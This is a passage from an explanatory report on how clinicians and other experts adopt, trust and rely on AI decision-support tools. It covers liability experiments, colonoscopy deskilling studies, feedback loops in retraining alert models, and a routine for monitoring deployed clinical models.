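Storm forecasters, by contrast, can see within days where a storm went. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict a storm's position and strength up to five days ahead and usually update the forecast every six hours. The centre later calculates the distance between the predicted and actual positions, both for its own forecasts and for those of the models its forecasters consulted.

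Forecasters compare several models instead of accepting or rejecting one. They also average the models' forecasts, and the average is often more accurate than most of the individual models because some errors cancel. If one model puts a storm 100 kilometres too far east and another puts it 60 kilometres too far west, the average is only 20 kilometres off. But if both are too far east by the same distances, the average is 80 kilometres off, which is worse than the better model alone. So forecasters need to know which models tend to make the same mistakes, just as a radiologist needs to know how much of a model's evidence is new.

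In 2025 the centre's forecasters began working with an experimental cyclone model from Google DeepMind. It learned patterns from past weather and storms, whereas traditional models calculate the weather from the equations of physics. It produces 50 possible versions of a storm's path and strength, up to 15 days ahead. How much these versions differ gives forecasters some idea of how uncertain the forecast is.

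The model did very well in its first Atlantic season. In a preliminary analysis, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, found that its average error five days ahead was about 165 nautical miles (306 kilometres), compared with about 360 nautical miles (667 kilometres) for the main American global model. In October, the centre's forecasters also drew on the Google model when they predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly. Melissa later hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category.

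One season is a small sample. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and not all of them lasted long enough to test a five-day forecast. Successive forecasts for the same storm also tend to share errors, so they aren't independent tests. A good track forecast doesn't guarantee a good forecast of rain or flooding. The comparison with the American model is also little help in measuring what the forecasters added. That would require comparing their official forecasts with the Google model's for the same storms and times.

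Forecasters can work out how far to trust a new model as they use it. They can keep the older models beside it, watch its errors from storm to storm, and give it more or less weight as the record grows. Dispatchers get much less practice at judging alerts. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests better if they had handled more than four in six years. With so few cases each, dispatchers can't learn from experience alone how reliable an alert is. Researchers in Copenhagen could check every alert against a national register of cardiac arrests, so a dispatch centre with a similar register could tell its staff which alerts had been right.

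## Why experts take up a tool or refuse it

Copenhagen's dispatchers saw the cardiac arrest alerts whether they wanted to or not. Many other tools do nothing until an expert opens them, and some experts never open them.

### Buying, using and following

An organisation first has to buy or build a tool and make it available. Adoption means that an expert regularly chooses to consult it, and reliance is how far the expert then follows its advice.

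Experts may not use a tool that their organization has installed, and using it may not change their decisions. Reinmund and colleagues cite software that produced medical histories for doctors, who rarely saw them because the nurses were too busy to print and deliver them. A doctor may open a risk calculator before every operation and never change a plan because of it. Some calculators are free online, so doctors can adopt them without a purchase.

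Suppose a tool could prevent 20 errors per 1,000 patients if doctors always consulted it and took all its good advice. If they consult it for 40% of patients and follow half of the good advice, it prevents 4. A better model that could prevent 25 errors would prevent 5 at the same rates of use. Getting doctors to consult the original tool for 80% of patients would prevent 8. This example leaves out the harm from bad advice.

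Surveys often measure AI use in general rather than adoption of a particular tool. *81% of Doctors Now Use AI, But Who Owns the Liability?* (Pennic, 2026) reports that over 80% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. The average physician had 2.3 uses for it. A doctor who uses AI only to draft letters would count as a user, so the figure is weak evidence of how many physicians use AI for high-stakes decisions.

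### The Carnegie Mellon interviews

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 Americans: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Five were mainly researchers rather than practitioners. The study groups their reasons for using or avoiding AI into four factors.

Whether experts take up a tool depends partly on their background and partly on what they think of the model. People with long experience often trust their own judgement more than a tool that lacks context. A participant from law complained that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer who predicts reoffending, but not a risk score. Several participants preferred chatbots to one-off recommendations because they could ask questions, as they would with a colleague.

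Experts also consider the consequences for themselves, such as lawsuits, damage to their reputation or extra work. Judges, for example, may fear that a bad decision made with AI will hurt them in a later election. Finally, experts think about the effects on patients or clients and on their employer, whose aims may differ from their own.

### Why journalists use a tool that doctors avoid

The study applies these factors to software that finds and organises relevant documents. All four journalists found it extremely helpful, and participants from law and the public sector described using it too. Doctors could use it to review patients' histories, but the medical participants said this was rare. The interviews suggest these differences:

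| Factor | Journalism | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Reporters often cover unfamiliar subjects | Specialists are confident in their own judgement |
| View of the model | It simplifies research | Its safety and added value are unclear, and doctors already have validated risk scores |
| Consequences | Perhaps a mild reprimand for a mistake | Perhaps a malpractice claim |
| Effects on others | The employer gets more stories | The patient may come to harm |

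Law fits this contrast less well. Lawyers are also confident specialists, and missing a document can have serious legal consequences for them, yet they use the software, so high stakes alone don't keep a profession from using AI. Searching large sets of documents was already a standard stage of a lawsuit, and faster searches can lower clients' bills.

Doctors aren't opposed to AI in general either. The medical participants liked tools that rewrite medical text to suit a patient's reading level, while neither participant from law mentioned using AI to adapt their communications. Opinions of a model can also go out of date. When a public health worker asked a model for vaccine analogies, it suggested a soccer game for Latino communities and a bulletproof vest for Black communities. It no longer did this when the worker tried again later.

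Two interviews are too few to say what lawyers avoid. The researchers also came up with their explanations after they knew which professions used which tools, and four factors that can each encourage or discourage use could explain almost any pattern. A better test would be to predict a new tool's uptake before it launches. Yu and Talwalkar turned the factors into a checklist that developers could use for this, but have not tested it.

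### Conditions that recur

Ercia, Yip and colleagues (2026), in *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England*, asked 18 people about software that predicts liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy. The software could spare low-risk patients some blood tests, but hospital protocols require a test before every treatment. One doctor said that even when a patient's results made kidney failure unlikely, "you would still expect to do another blood test". An accurate prediction would therefore not reduce testing until somebody changed the protocol. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, and none of the participants had used the software. Both interviewers worked for the company that built the software's web platform.

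The VOCAL-Penn score, by contrast, has more than 15,000 users a year. It estimates the risk of death or serious liver problems after surgery for patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* (Khan, Bolas and Mahmud, 2025) is based on interviews with 22 clinicians, most of them liver specialists. Eighteen knew the score, but only nine used it regularly. The clinicians wanted few inputs, a result in under a minute, and access through the patient's record or a website they already used. One had taken a screenshot of a result on a phone and sent it straight to the surgeon.

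The VOCAL-Penn score predicts the risks of surgery better than two older scores, Child–Turcotte–Pugh and MELD-Na, but the older scores are still more widely available. Each of them takes less than 30 seconds, and this convenience may partly make up for their lower accuracy. They also persist partly because doctors use them for other purposes.

At a hospital in Queensland, Australia, researchers had introduced a score called AIME-Frail to help pharmacists find patients at risk of harm from medicines, but the pharmacists didn't use it enough for it to have much effect. Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm*, then interviewed 22 doctors, pharmacists and information specialists about such tools. Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, reviewed 32 studies of family doctors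 and their patients. Similar requests recur across these settings:

| Condition | Cancer care | VOCAL-Penn | Queensland | Primary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little extra work | Fits the existing treatment pathway | Few inputs, fast result | Calculates the score automatically | Works within the patient record |
| Relevant evidence | Tests on varied drugs, cancers and patients | Tests at other hospitals, more data on women | Proof of benefit, thresholds to suit each ward | Evidence of better outcomes |
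| A clear next action | New written instructions | Helps plan care after surgery | Set actions for each score | A clear role in care |
| Freedom to disagree | Not a main theme | Not a main theme | A way to override and comment | Doctors keep the final decision |

The last two conditions can conflict, because a rule that tells pharmacists exactly what to do leaves little room for judgement. A hospital could make the action a default that a pharmacist can decline by giving a reason. If pharmacists often declined it, the hospital would know that the score or the action needed changing.

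Interviews record people's reasons for using or refusing a tool, but don't measure how much each reason affects use. A pharmacist who says she ignores a score because of data entry might still ignore it once the computer fills in the data. People interested in technology are also more likely to volunteer for interviews, and most of the Queensland participants had little or no experience with such tools. Chan and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed. Doctors in Haifa used SHAKED less each week even though reviewers approved nearly all the outputs they sampled, so good output doesn't guarantee use. To measure how data entry affects use, a hospital could randomly give some wards an automatic version of a score and others a manual one, and compare how often staff use them.

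### Designing a tool with its users

Several studies in Chan and colleagues' review report that involving clinicians in design (co-design) makes tools easier to use and more widely adopted. Co-design could help by catching a badly chosen prediction target early. Reinmund and colleagues describe child welfare workers who needed to know whether a child was in immediate danger, but whose tool predicted the long-term risk of another referral. Managers often make such choices early, with long-term costs in mind. A caseworker at the first meeting could have pointed out the mismatch, and might also have asked who would enter the data.

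Co-design can't solve every problem. In one of Reinmund and colleagues' workshops, a participant described how testing a tool for eye doctors had started a dispute over the doctors' right to disagree with it. A design team can bring such a dispute into the open, but the hospital's leaders have to settle it. Designers also can't rewrite a chemotherapy protocol or decide who is liable for a mistake.

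The evidence that co-design increases adoption is weak. Even the high use of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, may have had other causes. Clinicians who volunteer for design meetings may also want different things from colleagues who don't volunteer.

### Blame for following advice and for rejecting it

Doctors may be accused of not thinking if they follow bad advice, or of ignoring a warning if they reject good advice. All ten physicians quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that uncritical reliance on AI could amount to negligence. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted the AI's advice. Records of when staff override a tool help a hospital improve it, but they could also become evidence against the staff.

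The standard in malpractice law is, broadly, whether a doctor acted as a competent colleague would have. Some legal scholars therefore predicted that doctors would avoid AI advice that departs from standard treatment, even though AI may help most when it gives such advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction with about 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

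For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German physicians. The table shows how reasonable each group found the doctor's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
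|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | For it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Against it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | For it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Against it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The results contradict the scholars' prediction. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, no group rated doctors who followed the recommendation much lower than doctors who refused. For the same dose, the AI's support raised American ratings by about 1.2 points in 2020 but only 0.4 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, or the two recruitment companies may have supplied different kinds of people. Both experiments used a single story and asked for ratings, not verdicts.

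In radiology experiments, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that just over 56% sided with the patient when the case was a brain bleed and AI wasn't mentioned. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that it was 72.9% when the AI had caught the bleed, and 78.7% when the AI had caught a lung cancer that the radiologist missed.

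Agreeing with the AI therefore protected the radiologist only slightly, while disagreeing with a correct AI considerably weakened the radiologist's case. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong helped the defence, cutting the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

The order of work also affected the verdicts. In a second experiment, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already on record, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty. The share was 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before getting the AI's result. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions,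 so the first reading protected only the doctor in the experiment. In practice it might also help patients by giving the radiologist an independent view, but it takes time.

Real jurors deliberate and hear from expert witnesses, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. Still, a lawsuit typically concerns a patient who was harmed, not the many others whose false alarms the radiologist rightly dismissed, so doctors have a reason to order too many tests. If fear of a lawsuit makes a radiologist treat a miss as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary scan instead of 50, the chance of disease that justifies a scan drops from about 2% to about 1%, and more healthy patients get scans.

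People may also blame the user because they can't hold software responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the fault for harm involving generative AI. About a third gave the AI system some of the blame, but when they learned that it could not legally bear fault, they often shifted that blame to its user or the victim.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

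American courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most states the care provider remains liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

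In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. The association represents doctors' interests, but its argument has some merit, because a radiologist can't inspect a model's training data and its developer can. But a doctor with no liability would have less reason to check the AI's advice. The law may also come to penalise doctors who avoid AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care.

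In the European Union, national law mostly governs claims against doctors. In Germany, the patient generally has to prove negligence, and judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue developers because it treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect need not prove that the developer was negligent. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier. Even where a patient can sue the developer, the doctor can still be liable for carelessly following or rejecting an AI system's advice.

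### Whether more trust is the goal

Chan and colleagues conclude that adoption depends less on what the technology can do than on strengthening trust, fitting AI into existing work and preserving relationships with patients. The argument for strengthening trust is that experts often don't follow good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts, although reviewers approved of most of the advice.

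Trust can have little to do with accuracy. Lam and colleagues found that their participants' trust came from a general confidence in technology and from earlier changes, such as the switch from paper to electronic records. People who trust a tool for these reasons would trust a bad one as readily as a good one. Lam and colleagues recommend building trust by involving clinicians early, and also call for evidence of performance and regular audits. Without that evidence, early involvement could lead clinicians to support a tool that doesn't work well.

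Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 20 patients in a yes-or-no decision, so one of them is right each time. A strong model is right about 14 of the 20 and a weak one about 6. The table shows the errors the doctor corrects by switching to the model's answer, minus the errors this introduces:

| How often the doctor switches | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| For half the patients, regardless of who is right | 7 − 3 = +4 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
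| For all the patients | 14 − 6 = +8 | 6 − 14 = −8 |

Greater trust doubles the benefit of the strong model and the harm from the weak one. A doctor who could tell good advice from bad would do better still. If she followed the strong model on 12 of the 14 patients it was right about, and on only 2 of the other 6, she would have a net gain of 10.

A hospital that trains staff to use a tool should measure, before and after the training, how often they follow the tool's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. If both rates rise by the same amount, the staff have become more trusting but no better at judging the advice.

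## Expert skill and model accuracy after deployment

A hospital that has measured how well its staff use a tool will have to do so again, because a system that works at launch can get worse. Patients, equipment and treatments change, and experts may lose skills they no longer practise. The model also affects the records that will be used to train its successor.

Amusa and colleagues mention a sepsis model that staff temporarily switched off during the Covid-19 pandemic, when its alerts rose by 43%. Medical practice can change just as suddenly. If a safety warning rules out a drug, programmers can rewrite a fixed rule by hand. But as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out, a learned model has no past data on the new practice to retrain on.

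### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software arrived with three months after:

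| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

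However, the last row of the table shows that even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in slightly fewer patients than before it was introduced, though that difference could be chance. If the drop is real, either doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered detection whether or not the software was on. One possible cause is a heavier workload, which Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025). Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. A change in the patients' age or sex is a less likely cause, because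 adjusting for both barely altered the result.

The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors did about a quarter of the unassisted examinations, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. People with unusually high results in one period tend to get more ordinary results in the next, whatever happens in between. The researchers accept that this may explain the large falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

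*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in other measures. This objection is weak. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth and only narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, but they were so rare that the data can't rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

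In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but interpret it as "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and focus more on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular sessions with the software off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

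If the fall was real, it also affects how to interpret trials of the software. The software seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when only the later examinations are compared, but a comparison with the period before its introduction shows no benefit.

### Later evidence on lost skill

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

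| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's polyp detection rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after removal, without adjusting for differences between patients, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The less experienced doctors were still learning the job, and their examinations in the last phase came nearly two years after their first on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

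Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. Even so, any loss would still affect a hospital that uses such a tool every day if the tool suddenly crashed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, tested a situation closer to that one. One centre put the software in half its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. The study was not randomised, and three years is again long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary learning. Because two larger studies found no decline, the Polish result is probably largely due to workload or chance,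 though a smaller loss remains possible.

Other studies offer more worrying but less direct evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people, in which those who had used AI for tasks such as mathematics and reading did worse without it afterwards and gave up more easily. That may show a drop in effort rather than the loss of a skill built over decades. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes radiotherapy staff who became worse at planning treatment by hand after using AI, but it relies on their own accounts and an informal exercise with a couple of them.

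Some lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery couldn't open an abdomen when something went wrong. Later techniques let them fix many of those complications without open surgery. The comparison works only where something other than the lost skill can make up for a failed tool, and doctors whose polyp detection software fails during an examination have to find the polyps themselves. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

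### Whether tools can teach

Software can also improve its users' own skills, though the evidence so far is mixed. In a field experiment on diagnosing lung cancer, Khanna and colleagues found that training medical students with AI improved their diagnoses, and that students who also had AI help while diagnosing were the most accurate. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which trainee radiologists learned to read breast ultrasound. Those who practised with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone, but the trial had only 12 trainees across the three groups.

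In *Learning from the machine*, trainees using software that marked findings on chest X-rays detected 53% of abnormalities, compared with 43% for trainees without it. When the first group later worked without the software, they detected 44% and the other group detected 46%, so the trainees had learned nothing measurable from using it.

How much people learn from a tool may depend on how much they practice with it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of students. In one, they improved at spotting hip fractures after 100 practice cases, while the other used 15 chest X-ray cases and found no significant benefit. The tasks also differed, since checking for a hip fracture is a single yes-or-no question, whereas a chest X-ray can show many things. The fall in red alerts among Penda's clinicians may also reflect learning from a tool.

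### How a correct warning becomes a false alarm

A model can lose accuracy because its warnings work. Suppose it flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra care, and misses another 25. Staff act on the alerts and prevent 60 deteriorations:

| | Without extra care | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Apparent false alarms | 100 | 160 |
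| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 100 / 125 = 80% | 40 / 65 = 62% |

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors act on it and prevent the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will develop dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors give fluids and a steroid in time, the pressure never drops, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

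Naive retraining uses those records as if they showed patients' risk without an alert. If the 200 flagged patients had similar readings, the new model would learn that such patients have a 20% risk instead of 50%. With a decision threshold of 30%, it would stop alerting staff to them, and up to 100 would deteriorate instead of 40. The next round of retraining would restore the alert, because the records would show the 50% risk again.

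Scotland faced this problem when it replaced the old version of SPARRA, a score that shows family doctors which patients are likely to need emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that doctors could already see the old version's scores and might act on them, which would alter the admissions data used to train the new version.

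The feedback can also make a bad model look good. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies, the death counts as a correct prediction.

### Retraining on records that the model has changed

A hospital can start by recording which treatments each patient received and when. Developers can then include treatment in the model and use it to estimate the risk without treatment. This works only if the records include enough untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Staff usually treat the patients who worry them most, for reasons they may not write down, so untreated patients are often healthier than their readings suggest. The asthma patients with pneumonia posed the same problem. The simulated doctor in *2-Step Agent* also made errors because it lacked treatment records.

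Withholding a random share of alerts avoids the guesswork. The software still calculates every score, and developers learn from what happens to the patients whose alerts were withheld. If it withheld 10% of the 200 alerts, about 10 of those 20 patients would deteriorate, which gives the right risk of 50%. With only 20 patients, however, 10 deteriorations would be compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Withholding the alerts would also lead to about 6 deteriorations that staff could have prevented.

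Randomly withholding an alert is hard to justify once a hospital knows that the alert saves lives. Withholding advice does much less harm in the case that *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates, where software advises doctors not to order a blood test whose result it can predict. When doctors follow the advice, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Randomly withholding it means only that some patients have a test they didn't need. Learning instead from cases in which doctors ignored the advice could be misleading, because doctors probably ignore it for particular patients, and often for reasons missing from the record.

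*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) discusses a related option, a permanent "hold-out" set of patients whom the score does not influence.

A causal estimate uses evidence about how well the treatment works. If a trial has shown that the care given after an alert prevents 60% of deteriorations, and every flagged patient received it, developers can work back from the 40 in the records:

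40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 60%. The original number would be 80 if care prevented 50%, and about 133 if it prevented 70%. A hospital with only a rough estimate should try several values before using any of them to change a threshold.

### Overrides as data

Each override is an expert's claim that the model was wrong, or at least unhelpful. Amusa and colleagues cite studies in which staff overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, so a hospital can collect many overrides. It can't retrain the model on them directly, because some will be mistakes.

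The first step is to log a reason when the expert overrides the model. A short list of options is enough, such as "already treating", "reading is wrong" and "long-standing condition", with room for a comment. Busy staff will sometimes pick whichever option closes the dialog box fastest, so the reason is a clue to what happened but isn't reliable enough to use as a label.

A second expert reviews a random sample of alerts, including some that staff accepted. Suppose staff override 400 of 1,000 alerts, and the reviewer checks 100 overridden alerts and 100 accepted ones without knowing which are which. The reviewer judges that the alert was wrong in 60 of the overridden cases and 15 of the accepted ones. At those rates, the model was wrong in about 240 of the 400 overrides, staff were wrong in the other 160, and staff accepted about 90 wrong alerts. Treating every override as a model error would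 put about 160 wrong labels into the training data and overlook those 90 alerts. The reviewer also needs to check some patients who triggered no alert, to find cases the model missed.

The reviewer should first judge each case on what was known at the time, without seeing the outcome, since a patient who stayed well may have done so because of treatment. Reviewers will disagree about some cases, as the physicians who rated Penda's notes did, so two people should read part of the sample. Only then can the hospital decide what to change:

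| What the review finds | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudged facts it had | It flagged a fast pulse that the record explains | Correct the label and retrain |
| The model lacked a fact | A nurse saw that the patient looked well but didn't record it | Find a way to record the fact |
| The expert was wrong | A later test confirmed the infection that the expert had ruled out | Keep the label and tell the expert |
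| The alert was right but late | Staff were already giving antibiotics | Change the timing of the alert |

Only the first row is clearly a reason to retrain on the same inputs.

### A monitoring routine

Few of the deployments that Amusa and colleagues reviewed came with a description of ongoing monitoring, and *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that many models in use lack a plan for updating. A basic routine needs four measures:

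| Measure | What to check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert volume, weekly | Alerts per 100 patients, by ward and patient group | The total can stay the same while alerts go to the wrong patients |
| Calibration, monthly | Predicted and actual events at each level of risk | Prevented events look like overestimated risk |
| Override rate, monthly | Overrides by reason and by ward | A low rate may mean that staff have stopped checking |
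| Outcomes, quarterly | Deaths, transfers to intensive care, time to treatment | Other changes in care can hide or imitate an effect |

Alert volume is the fastest measure to react. A weekly count would pick up a 43% rise long before anyone could measure its effect on deaths. But *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) shows that a stable total can hide a serious fault. In one experiment, the system flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores, and the researchers added laboratory results to the model. Patients with results moved up the list and displaced others. Among patients who needed admission but had no results, the share flagged was 72% to 80% lower in every racial group than after retraining without the new data. For those on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. Changing how the system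 drew up the alert list solved this, but keeping the old model and adding a term for the laboratory results did not, because patients with results still overtook the rest.

Calibration and override rates are easier to interpret together. If a model seems to overestimate risk, but staff accept most of its alerts and treat the patients, the treatment may be preventing the outcomes the model predicted. If staff override most of the alerts and the patients stay well without treatment, the model probably does overestimate risk. A hospital that looks only at the calibration chart might retrain the model in both cases.

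Outcomes matter most but are the hardest to attribute to the tool. Good accuracy is no substitute for measuring them. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that accuracy doesn't show how many bad outcomes an alert prevents. For example, a model could predict every cardiac arrest on a ward five minutes ahead, but its alerts would save few patients if the treatment takes an hour to work.

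None of the four measures would reveal that experts are losing skill, so van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately auditing performance with and without AI. Norway already collects much of the necessary data for colonoscopy in its national registry, Gastronet, which records each doctor's detection rate and the time spent inspecting the bowel. Pedersen and colleagues used the registry for their trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each period, far more than one doctor does in a few months. The hospital could pool its doctors' results, or ask each doctor once or twice a year to find the growths in the same set of recorded examinations. Doctors may concentrate harder in a test than in routine work, so a good score would show that they still have the skill, but not that they use it whenever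 the software is off.
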